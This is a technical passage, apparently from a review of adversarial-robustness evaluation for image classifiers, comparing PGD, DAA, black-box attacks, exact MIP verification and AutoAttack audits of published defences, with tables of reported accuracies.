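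| EXP (learned distribution, white-box) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 200 gradients |
| NATTACK | no | yes | yes | no | no | up to 180,000 queries |
| Ilyas and colleagues' attack | no | yes | no, a target class | no | no | 11,550 queries (median) |
| Square Attack | no | yes | yes | no | no | up to 10,000 queries |
| Boundary Attack | no | no, label only | yes | no | no | many more queries than score-based attacks |
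| Transferred PGD | only the substitute's | no | yes | usually, to train the substitute | yes | no queries, only gradients on the substitute |

Needing the true label rarely stops attackers, because they usually know what their own image shows. If they don't, they can use the model's prediction on the unaltered image, which matches the true label if the model is right.

The gradient and query counts come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. A gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, while a query takes only a forward pass. Query counts also leave out work on the attacker's own machine. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, point out that training a substitute model on ImageNet takes a lot of computation, and Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, want evaluators to count local running time as well. Suya and colleagues also added a substitute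 model to a weak query-based attack, which improved it enough to overturn a published claim that another attack was better.

### DAA's need for a batch

In DAA-BLOB, the step for one image includes the loss gradients of the other images in the batch, and the attacker needs each image's label to compute its gradient. DAA-DGF uses only the other images' positions, but after the first step those positions also depend on the labels, because the attacker has moved each image along its own loss gradient.

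An evaluator already has the labels the attack needs, because measuring accuracy requires a labelled test set. Using them in the attack doesn't invalidate the result, since the model's weights stay fixed.

An attacker who wants to get a single photograph past a classifier has no such batch, and with a batch of one, DAA is just PGD. The attacker could add 199 other images, but each step would then take 200 gradients to perturb the one photograph, and a run of 200 steps would take 40,000. Fifty runs of PGD, which take 10,000 gradients per image, made the secret MNIST network misclassify more digits than a single run of DAA-BLOB did on average. An attacker with one image would therefore do better with PGD, using a quarter as many gradients.

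An attacker with many images to submit over time could reduce the work per image by recording the paths of the 199 companions once and reusing them for every new image. The companions' paths would no longer depend on the new image, so this would only approximate DAA, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### When the batch changes

Zheng and colleagues used batches of 200 for their main MNIST result. The choice of size affects the strength of the attack. Suppose that most pairs of images are about the median distance apart, so that each kernel value is 1/M. Substituting the bandwidth rule into the DAA-BLOB update gives a repulsion proportional to

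$$\frac{(M-1)\ln M}{M^2}$$

The DAA paper doesn't include this calculation. Relative to a batch of 200, the repulsion changes as follows:

| Batch size M | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative repulsion | 0 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

An evaluator who halves the batch to save memory therefore makes the repulsion about 1.7 times as strong, even if the weight c stays the same. On this estimate, using the whole test set as the batch would make DAA-BLOB nearly the same as PGD, although Zheng and colleagues regard that batch as ideal in theory. Unusually close pairs would weaken the effect, because their kernel values fall more slowly as the batch grows. At half the median distance, the kernel value is 0.27 in a batch of 200 and 0.10 in a batch of 10,000.

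DAA-DGF, by contrast, adds up the forces from the other images without dividing by M, so doubling the batch roughly doubles the total force unless the evaluator also lowers the constant γ.

How DAA-BLOB changes an image also depends on which other images are in the batch. In the earlier example with two one-pixel images, the first had brightness 0.5 and its neighbour 0.7, and DAA-BLOB moved the first pixel down. If the neighbour were at 0.3, the repulsion would push the first pixel up.

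Several routine choices therefore affect DAA but not PGD. Sorting the test set by class, testing only the first 1,000 images, or dropping images that an earlier run has already broken changes the neighbours of the remaining images under DAA. PGD gives the same result in each case if every image keeps its own starting point. To make a DAA result repeatable, an evaluator has to publish the batch size, the image order and the random seed for the shuffles, along with the usual settings.

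Checking a result is much easier than repeating the search. If an evaluator publishes the perturbed images from a DAA run, others can check them the way MadryLab checked its contestants' entries, regardless of which batches the run used.

### The contests before and after the weights were released

The contests that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran provide a rare measurement of how much knowing the weights helps an attacker, because people attacked the same networks while the weights were secret and again after they were released. Before the release, contestants had the architecture, the training code and two public networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, which made them grey-box attackers in NIST's terms. The organisers also replied to each submission with the network's prediction for every image, so a contestant could learn a little about the target over many submissions.

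| Attack | Network used to prepare it | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CW loss | public, ordinary training | 96.08% | 85.23% |
| FGSM, CW loss | public, adversarial training | – | 67.25% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | public, ordinary training | 96.81% | – |
| PGD, cross-entropy | public, adversarial training | 97.79% | 63.39% |
| PGD | three adversarially trained copies | 93.54% | – |
| AdvGAN (generator network) | not the secret network | 92.76% | – |
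| FGSM, CW loss | secret | 96.40% | 54.92% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, one run | secret | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, with restarts | secret | 89.62% (50 runs) | 45.21% (10 runs) |

On MNIST, AdvGAN, the best black-box entry, reduced accuracy to 92.76%, and PGD with 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%, a gap of 3.1 points. Almost all of the gap comes from the restarts, since a single white-box run of PGD fooled the network on only 24 more digits than AdvGAN. But the benefit of restarts comes partly from having the weights, which let an attacker test fifty candidates for each digit and keep one that works. A contestant without the weights had to submit one candidate per digit and wait for a reply.

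The gap was much larger on CIFAR-10. PGD reduced accuracy to 63.39% when transferred from the public network and to 47.04% when run for 20 steps on the secret network, a difference of 16.4 points. This probably overstates the value of knowing the weights, because all four black-box entries on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 leaderboard are the organisers' baselines. On MNIST, outside contestants improved on the organisers' best transferred attack by 3.3 points.

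The two contests look more alike when compared by the number of errors the attacks caused. This comparison assumes that the secret networks classify unaltered images as accurately as the networks tested elsewhere, at 98.8% on MNIST and 87.3% on CIFAR-10. The best black-box entry, made without access to the weights, then caused about 66% as many errors as white-box PGD with restarts on MNIST, and about 59% as many as a single white-box run on CIFAR-10.

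The choice of substitute had a large effect. Carlini and colleagues advise making the substitute as similar to the target as possible. This worked on CIFAR-10, where FGSM broke about 1,800 more images when prepared on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. But on MNIST, PGD transferred better from the ordinary network. Florian Tramèr's entry, which attacked three adversarially trained copies, did much better than PGD from either network. A transfer test with only one substitute can therefore greatly understate what an attacker without the weights could do.

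### Worst case or realistic attacker

An evaluator who wants to know the worst case should give the attacker full knowledge, even if no real attacker would have it. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who can inspect the system may be able to search for it directly.

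They also apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key. The secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A network's weights don't fit this description well, because replacing them means training again, and Vassilev and colleagues list model extraction among the known attacks. Retraining also may not help much. The public and secret CIFAR-10 networks came from the same code, and adversarial examples made on one still reduced the other's accuracy to 63.39%.

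The risk from a realistic attacker depends on how many queries the service allows. Ilyas and colleagues' attack needed a median of 11,550 queries per image. If that median covers the successful attacks, a service that cut users off at that point would have stopped about half of those attacks. The protection also depends on the best attack available. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack, so a limit that once seemed safe can become inadequate even if the model doesn't change.

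An evaluator can match the test to the access users will have. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes a contest in which attackers saw only the model's final decision. The perturbation budget may need to change too. Vassilev and colleagues cite attackers who fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with stickers, and neither attack keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. White-box robust accuracy therefore doesn't measure the share of real attacks a model would withstand.

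### When the attacker who knows less does better

If a black-box attack lowers a model's accuracy more than a white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples. A common reason is gradient masking, which makes PGD less effective but doesn't affect attacks that never use the model's gradient.

The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε or −ε to the image. It then picks a square at random, changes the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and queries the model. If the change narrows the gap between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class, the attacker keeps it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

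On the secret MNIST network, the black-box Square Attack broke 137 more digits than PGD with 50 restarts. PGD with diversified starting points later broke slightly more digits than Square Attack, so the gradients were still useful. The black-box result showed that the earlier PGD search was poor, but not whether the cause was gradient masking or too few good starting points.

A defence called k-winners-take-all sets all but the k largest activations in each layer to zero. Small changes to the input can switch activations on and off, so the output jumps and the local gradient is a poor guide for an attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had the weights but estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations at each of 100 PGD steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with the defence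 from 50.0% to 0.16%, which showed that almost none of its apparent robustness was real. The attack needed two million perturbed inputs per image, so the result is weak evidence about what an attacker with limited queries could do.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks helps detect gradient masking only if the white-box attack is strong. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) expects every white-box attack it tests, including one-step FGSM, to beat the black-box attack SPSA on a network without masking. That is too strict for FGSM, because curvature in the loss alone can let a long black-box search beat a single step. On MNIST, transferred FGSM fooled the network on 32 more digits than white-box FGSM did, while one run of white-box PGD fooled it on over 350 more than either. An evaluator should compare the black-box result with the strongest white-box attack before suspecting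 masking.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing the attacks image by image. A black-box attack may be weaker than PGD on average and still succeed on images where PGD failed. More than a few such images would be a warning sign that doesn't show up in the averages.

A defence that shows no signs of gradient masking may still be vulnerable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds randomness to the network. The defence showed none of the five usual signs of masking, such as black-box attacks beating white-box ones, yet it was vulnerable once the attacker averaged gradients over the randomness. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient-free attacks fail most often on randomised models, so gradient-based and gradient-free attacks can both look weak on the same model.

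A differentiable model does not guarantee useful gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking in networks with no component that would obviously cause it. The paper also warns that AutoAttack's version for randomised defences contains only gradient attacks, which can fail when a model masks its gradients. An evaluator who uses that version has to add a gradient-free attack. If the model rounds or thresholds its scores, the added attack should be decision-based, because the scores a score-based attack relies on may not change from one query to the next.

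## Checking attacks against exact verification

If DAA breaks images that PGD doesn't, PGD has missed some adversarial examples, but comparing the two attacks can't show how many both missed. Exact verification can show this for small networks. For each image, a solver either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that there is none, and the share of images with such a proof is the true robust accuracy.

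### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translate the whole attack problem into linear constraints. The budget is easy to write this way because it sets a minimum and maximum value for each pixel. Most layers of a network are also linear, except the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

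Let s be the input to a ReLU and t = max(s, 0) its output. The verifier first computes bounds l and u such that l ≤ s ≤ u for every allowed version of the image. If l is negative and u is positive, it adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

$$t\ge 0,\qquad t\ge s,\qquad t\le u\,a,\qquad t\le s-l\,(1-a)$$

For example, suppose an image has one pixel of brightness x = 0.5 and the attack budget is 0.3, so the attack can set x anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The network has one ReLU with input s = x − 0.6 and output t, and the true class's score exceeds the wrong one's by 0.1 − t. The input s then ranges from l = −0.4 to u = 0.2, so the last two constraints become t ≤ 0.2a and t ≤ s + 0.4(1 − a).

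| | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the constraints force | t = 0 and s ≤ 0 | t = s and s ≥ 0 |
| Brightness | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Lead of the true class | 0.1 | 0.7 − x |
| Smallest lead | 0.1 | −0.1, at x = 0.8 |

The second case contains an adversarial example. If the budget were 0.15 instead, x could not exceed 0.65 and the lead could not fall below 0.05, so checking both cases would prove the network robust on this image.

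PGD would often fail here at the larger budget. The ReLU outputs zero below 0.6, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. Two-thirds of random starting points lie in that range.

A network with k undecided ReLUs has up to 2^k cases, far too many to check one by one. Two things usually reduce the number. First, a ReLU whose input can't change sign within the budget needs no variable. In one network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image were undecided at a budget of 0.1. Second, the solver starts with an easier problem in which the variable a can take any value between 0 and 1. If this looser problem allows no misclassification, the image is robust and the solver doesn't need to split it into cases. On the same network, over 95% of the test digits needed no splitting.

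The easier problem allows some outputs that the real network can't produce. At x = 0.6, for example, the true output of the ReLU is 0, but setting a to 2/3 allows t = 0.133, enough for a misclassification. These extra outputs don't affect the result for this one-pixel network, because the worst case in the easier problem is at x = 0.8, where the real network gives the same output. With more pixels, even one undecided ReLU can create a worst case that the real network can't reach, and over many layers the errors can add up.

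Tighter bounds reduce this slack, so Tjeng and colleagues put much of their effort into computing l and u. They start with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions of each input, and use a slower method only for ReLUs that are still undecided. Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, raised the average time per digit from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds on the same network.

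### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier and PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The table converts their reported error rates to accuracies. A range means that the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives PGD's failure rate on images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered but that have an adversarial example within the budget.

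| Network | Budget | No attack | PGD | True robust accuracy | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | |
| Certified training, small | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Certified training, small | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Certified training, small | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Certified training, small | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
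| Certified training, large | 0.1 | 98.81% | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 7–8% |
| Certified training, large | 0.3 | 88.84% | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 34% |
| PGD training, fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| PGD training, convolutional | 0.1 | 99.04% | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 3–50% |
| Semidefinite certified training | 0.1 | 95.82% | 88.49% | 69.19–85.64% | 28–72% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
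| Certified training, small | 2/255 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 15–18% |
| Certified training, residual | 8/255 | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 18–23% |

Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the semidefinite version computes that bound in a different way.

PGD overstated robust accuracy on every network, by 0.27 points in the first row and 9.76 in the fourth. As expected, the solver also found an adversarial example for every image that PGD attacked successfully.

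These misses are probably larger than a careful evaluator would see today, because PGD seems to have had only one random start per image, and restarts would have found some of the missing examples. But even many restarts can miss some. On MadryLab's secret MNIST network, PGD with 50 restarts reduced accuracy to 89.62%, and the best later attack reduced it to 88.00%. If the network classifies 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, PGD missed at least 15% of the vulnerable ones.

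It is also unclear how far the table applies to ordinary adversarially trained networks. Four of the five exact results come from one architecture trained to be easy to certify. The fifth comes from a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, trained with a penalty on large weights. The PGD-trained convolutional network has the same architecture as the first network in the table, but 546 undecided ReLUs per image instead of 121. Verifying it took 136 seconds per image, and the solver left about 3% of the test set unresolved.

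### Which examples PGD missed

For each vulnerable digit, Tjeng and colleagues computed the smallest change that would fool the network, then grouped the digits by the size of that change. PGD nearly always succeeded when the change was well below the budget, but its success rate dropped sharply as the change approached the budget.

They argue that PGD succeeds only from starting points that lead uphill to an adversarial example. When the smallest change that causes misclassification is close to the budget, adversarial examples fill only a small part of the allowed region, and fewer starting points lead to them. In the one-pixel example, every start above 0.6 leads to one, although only images above 0.7 are misclassified.

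Even when the smallest change needed to fool the network was the same size, PGD did better on networks trained for small budgets than on those trained for large ones. Tjeng and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this pattern to make a network look robust under PGD when it isn't, by training it so that most of its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget.

Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill had earlier used exact verification on a small network to measure the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification. Zheng and colleagues cite their main result, that adversarial training with PGD increased this distance by a factor of 4.2. Exact measurement is useful here because an attack can only overestimate the distance. An attack that overestimated it more on the defended network than on the ordinary one would make the defence look better than it was.

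Zheng and colleagues treat the result as further support for the claim that PGD is a universal first-order attack. The factor of 4.2 shows that training against PGD made a network more robust, but PGD could be a good training method and still miss many adversarial examples when used as a test.

### When exact verification is too slow

For larger networks, a verifier can stop early or use only the easier problem, and count the images it has proved robust. This gives a certified lower bound, which Bai and colleagues describe as "attack-agnostic" because it holds against every attack within the budget. If r is the true robust accuracy, A the accuracy left by an attack and C the certified accuracy, then

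$$A-C=(A-r)+(r-C)$$

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is the attack's error plus the certificate's error, and neither can be negative. If the gap is two points, the attack overstates robust accuracy by at most two points. We can learn little from a gap of 30 points, because either method could be responsible.

The exact results show how the error was divided in five cases. The certificates here are the best that earlier, incomplete methods produced for the same networks.

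| Network | Budget | PGD too high by | Certificate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training, small | 0.1 | 0.27 points | 1.44 points |
| PGD training, fully connected | 0.1 | 0.71 | 5.67 |
| Certified training, small | 0.2 | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| Certified training, small | 0.3 | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| Certified training, small | 0.4 | 9.76 | 13.51 |

The certificate was further from the exact result than PGD each time, but PGD accounted for over 40% of the gap between them at a budget of 0.4. A wide gap can therefore come partly from a weak attack, as well as from a weak certificate.

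Certificates are weakest on networks that weren't trained for certification. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best certified distance was less than half the true one, so a network robust to changes of 0.1 might be certifiable only for changes below 0.05. Training for certification narrows the gap but can greatly lower accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was only 2.0 points higher than the accuracy guaranteed by the older certificate, but the network classified just 27% of unaltered images correctly.

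Changing a network slightly can sometimes indicate which of the solver's bounds is further from the true value. The bounds for the network with semidefinite training were 16.5 points apart. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero. Its accuracy on unaltered digits fell by only 0.04 points, and the bounds narrowed to 81.74–84.97%. The new bounds don't apply to the original network, but they suggest that most of its undecided digits were robust and the solver had run out of time on them.

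Certificates from several methods can be combined, as attacks can. For the original network, an older verifier certified 372 digits on which the solver had timed out. Counting those raises the lower bound from 69.19% to 72.91%.

An exact solver that stops early may find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. On the first network in the table, the commercial solver Gurobi determined that 95.62% of the digits were robust. A free solver, GLPK, ran out of time on almost 4% of the digits, and its upper bound on the share of robust digits was 96.50%, compared with 95.89% for PGD.

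Tjeng and colleagues obtained their reported gaps using eight processor cores and a 20-minute limit. Later verifiers such as β-CROWN combine fast bounds with splitting into cases and run on graphics processors, so a current verifier would probably leave narrower gaps on the same networks.

### DAA on a provably trained network

Zheng and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained to be certifiable at a budget of 0.1. The results are in the preprint's appendix, but the conference version only mentions the test and links to the code. Each attack ran once, with cross-entropy as the loss, and DAA kept the same batches throughout instead of shuffling them. The table converts the reported accuracies into the number of the 10,000 test digits that the network misclassified under each attack.

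| Attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.12 | Budget 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 410 | 645 | 1,875 |
| DAA-BLOB | 413 | 693 | 2,411 |
| DAA-DGF | 447 | 687 | 2,376 |

Wong and Kolter's certificate guarantees an error below about 5.8%, or 580 digits, at a perturbation budget of 0.1. All three attacks produced error rates below that bound. The certificate means that no attack could have beaten PGD by more than about 170 digits at this budget.

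Wong and Kolter's network appears to be the first one in the table of exact results, because the certificates match and the two papers' PGD results differ by only one digit out of 10,000. If it is the same network, 438 of the digits are misclassified or have an adversarial example within 0.1. PGD found 410 and DAA-BLOB found 413, but DAA-DGF is reported to have found 447, nine more than the exact total.

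The two figures can't both be right for the same weights and budget. The weights may have differed, some of DAA-DGF's perturbations may have slightly exceeded the budget, the solver may have made numerical errors, or one of the figures may be a misprint. Saving and measuring the perturbed digits would show whether they stay within the budget. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, DAA-DGF's 37-digit lead over PGD at 0.1 isn't good evidence that it searches better. DAA-BLOB's lead is only three digits.

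DAA's advantage was much larger at a budget of 0.15, where DAA-BLOB found adversarial examples for 536 more digits than PGD did. A single run of PGD therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 5.4 points. The certificate doesn't cover this budget, so DAA may also have missed many examples. Fifty restarts of PGD might have removed much of DAA's lead, as they did on the secret MNIST network.

Croce and Hein found a similar pattern on MadryLab's network, where DAA's lead was largest just above the training budget. Results from the verifier suggest a possible reason. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of undecided ReLUs in the certifiably trained network rises abruptly once the budget exceeds about 0.102. When more ReLUs can switch on or off within the budget, the network is less linear, which would make PGD more likely to get stuck and give DAA's extra terms more chance to help.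 Nobody seems to have tested this connection.

### Using bounds to guide an attack

An attacker can use the same kind of bounds to choose where a gradient search starts. Wang and colleagues' Interval Attack computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small region around the current image, moves the image in the direction where those bounds leave more room for an error, and then runs an ordinary gradient attack such as PGD from there.

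In the one-pixel network, PGD is stuck at x = 0.5 because the gradient is zero. Suppose the attacker instead considers every brightness from 0.3 to 0.7. The ReLU's input s then lies between −0.3 and 0.1, and the straight-line upper bound on its output is

$$t\le 0.25\,(s+0.3)$$

This bound rises with brightness, so the attacker brightens the pixel. Once its brightness passes 0.6, the ReLU switches on and PGD can use the ordinary gradient to finish the attack.

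The region has to be wide enough to include the point where the network's behaviour changes. With brightness from 0.45 to 0.55, the ReLU would stay off and the bound would be flat too. An attacker using NATTACK faces a similar choice when setting the width of the random noise. But if the region is too wide, the bounds become so loose that they may point the attacker towards errors the network can't make. This only wastes time, because the attacker still checks the final image on the real network.

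Interval Attack fooled the MNIST leaderboard's network on 14 more digits than DAA's merged entry did. This is weak evidence that using bounds gives better starting points, because the contest didn't limit computation and the attack's code also contains a DAA step. A clearer test would run PGD from random starts and from starts chosen with bounds, using the same amount of computation for each, on a network whose exact robust accuracy is known. It would then compare the share of adversarial examples missed by an earlier PGD run that each method found.

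## Audits of defended models and the present standard test

Exact verification is too slow for most networks proposed as robust, so other researchers audit them with better attacks. These audits have lowered many published accuracies, some to zero. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, report there that most of the original evaluations relied on PGD or weaker versions of it.

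### Large scores and vanishing gradients

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with a new loss function and without adversarial examples, and reported 31.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. Croce and Hein attacked the same network in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*:

| Attack | Step size | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | ε/10 | 90.2% |
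| PGD, cross-entropy | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, scores divided by 1,000,000 | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, scores divided by 1,000,000 | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | none to set | 0.3% |

Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change any prediction, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. But it does change the gradient of cross-entropy, which is

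$$\nabla L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla Z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla Z_i$$

If the true class's score is 200 higher than each of the nine others, each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, can't store positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds every p_i to 0 and p_y to 1. Both parts of the gradient are then exactly zero, and PGD doesn't move. Dividing the scores by 100 reduces the lead to 2 and gives each wrong class a probability of about 6%, which is enough for PGD to take a signed step.

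The larger step helped only after the division, because a zero gradient produces no movement at any step size. An evaluator who varied only the step size would have measured 90.2% both times and might have concluded that the attack had converged.

Dividing the scores by a million may have been excessive. Once all ten scores are nearly equal, every class has a probability near 10%, and the gradient pushes the true class's score below the average of the ten instead of below the highest-scoring wrong class. This could be one reason PGD still left 2.5% accuracy. FAB uses the differences between scores and gives the same result at any scale.

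Other attacks confirm that the network has almost no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to under 0.5% at a budget of 0.031 by attacking the loss that Pang and colleagues had used for training. In the AutoAttack study, Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, reduced accuracy to 35.82%, far below the accuracy that PGD left with full access to the weights.

DAA with cross-entropy would probably fail here too. If the network is this confident on the whole batch, the image's own gradient and the kernel-weighted gradients are all zero, leaving only the repulsion between images, which contains no information about the classifier.

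The problem affects more than one defence. In a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, Croce and Hein found that almost every gradient component was zero until they divided the network's scores. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.67% under an improved PGD with cross-entropy, and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

### Steps that are too short or too few

PGD can also fail on a network with good gradients. In another paper, Pang and colleagues trained several networks to make different mistakes and combined their predictions. They tested the ensemble with PGD and two closely related attacks, running each for ten steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget. Ten such steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign.

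Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages, at a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs | 7% |
| A second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The step size and step count account for 38 of the 48 points, and the restarts for three. Breaking the last images required the second attack, which Brendel and colleagues published after the defence appeared. Using three attacks in the original evaluation added little, because all three follow the same gradient in nearly the same way.

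Adding steps to PGD eventually stops improving the attack. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes on four adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss soon levelled off, usually below the value a variable step size could reach.

### Defences that jump or behave randomly

Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. EMPIR, for example, combines three networks of different numerical precision and returns the class with the most votes, so a small change to the image usually has no effect on the output. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, which varies smoothly. A hundred steps reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget the developers had used.

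Randomness causes a different error. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it, so the gradient from one run reflects only one random choice of pixels. Expectation over transformation corrects for this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. ME-Net's original evaluation approximated the gradient of the reconstruction but didn't average over the draws. An attack that did both reduced accuracy to 15% at 8/255. Removing the preprocessing didn't make the attack stronger, so the network itself seemed to have some robustness.

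Averaging also removed most of the apparent benefit of a second random defence, mixup inference, which blends the input with other images before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, mixup inference had a reported accuracy of 57%, which fell to 43.9% when the attacker averaged the gradient over the blends. The same network without mixup inference had an accuracy of 42.5%.

A weak attack does more harm if developers also use it for training. Tramèr and colleagues found that ME-Net combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, presumably because the attack used in training had missed many adversarial examples.

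Learned perturbation distributions can help against defences of both kinds, as NATTACK's results suggest.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein wanted a test that works well without tuning for each network. Its first component, Auto-PGD, sets the step size automatically, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps.

The first step is 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if, since the last checkpoint, fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same and the best loss didn't improve. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The early steps therefore explore the allowed region, and the later ones refine the best result.

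The gaps between checkpoints shrink during the attack. In a run of 100 steps, the published formula puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous one raised the loss. Between the first two checkpoints, for example, 14 successful steps out of 19 would be too few, since the threshold is 14.25. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

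The second change is the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the true class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores or adding a constant to all of them does not change the loss. The third-highest score is necessary because dividing by the gap between the highest and second-highest would give exactly 1 for every correctly classified image, and the loss would have no gradient.

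DLR must differ from the CW loss in more than its invariance to scale, since PGD's signed steps already discard the size of the gradient. DLR's denominator also changes the direction of the step, favouring images on which one wrong class scores close to the true class and the third-ranked class scores far below both.

Croce and Hein compared both changes on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the setting that most often did best.

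| Loss | Fixed step, mean accuracy left | Auto-PGD, mean accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On average, replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while choosing the step size automatically with Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The DLR loss was only slightly more effective than the CW loss on average, but CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR on some networks and never more than 5 points lower.

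AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, in 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
3. A targeted version of FAB, also with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

The ensemble contains improved forms of PGD and a black-box random search, but not DAA. The paper doesn't discuss DAA, so it gives no reason for leaving it out. The stated criteria for choosing attacks were diversity and settings that carry over between networks. In Croce and Hein's comparison, DAA with its published settings had done badly on new networks.

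### How far published accuracies fell

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The median drop, calculated from the published tables, was 3.9 points. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD variant run with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

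The table shows eight of the models. The budget is 0.3 on MNIST, 0.031 for k-winners-take-all and 8/255 for the rest.

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
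| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
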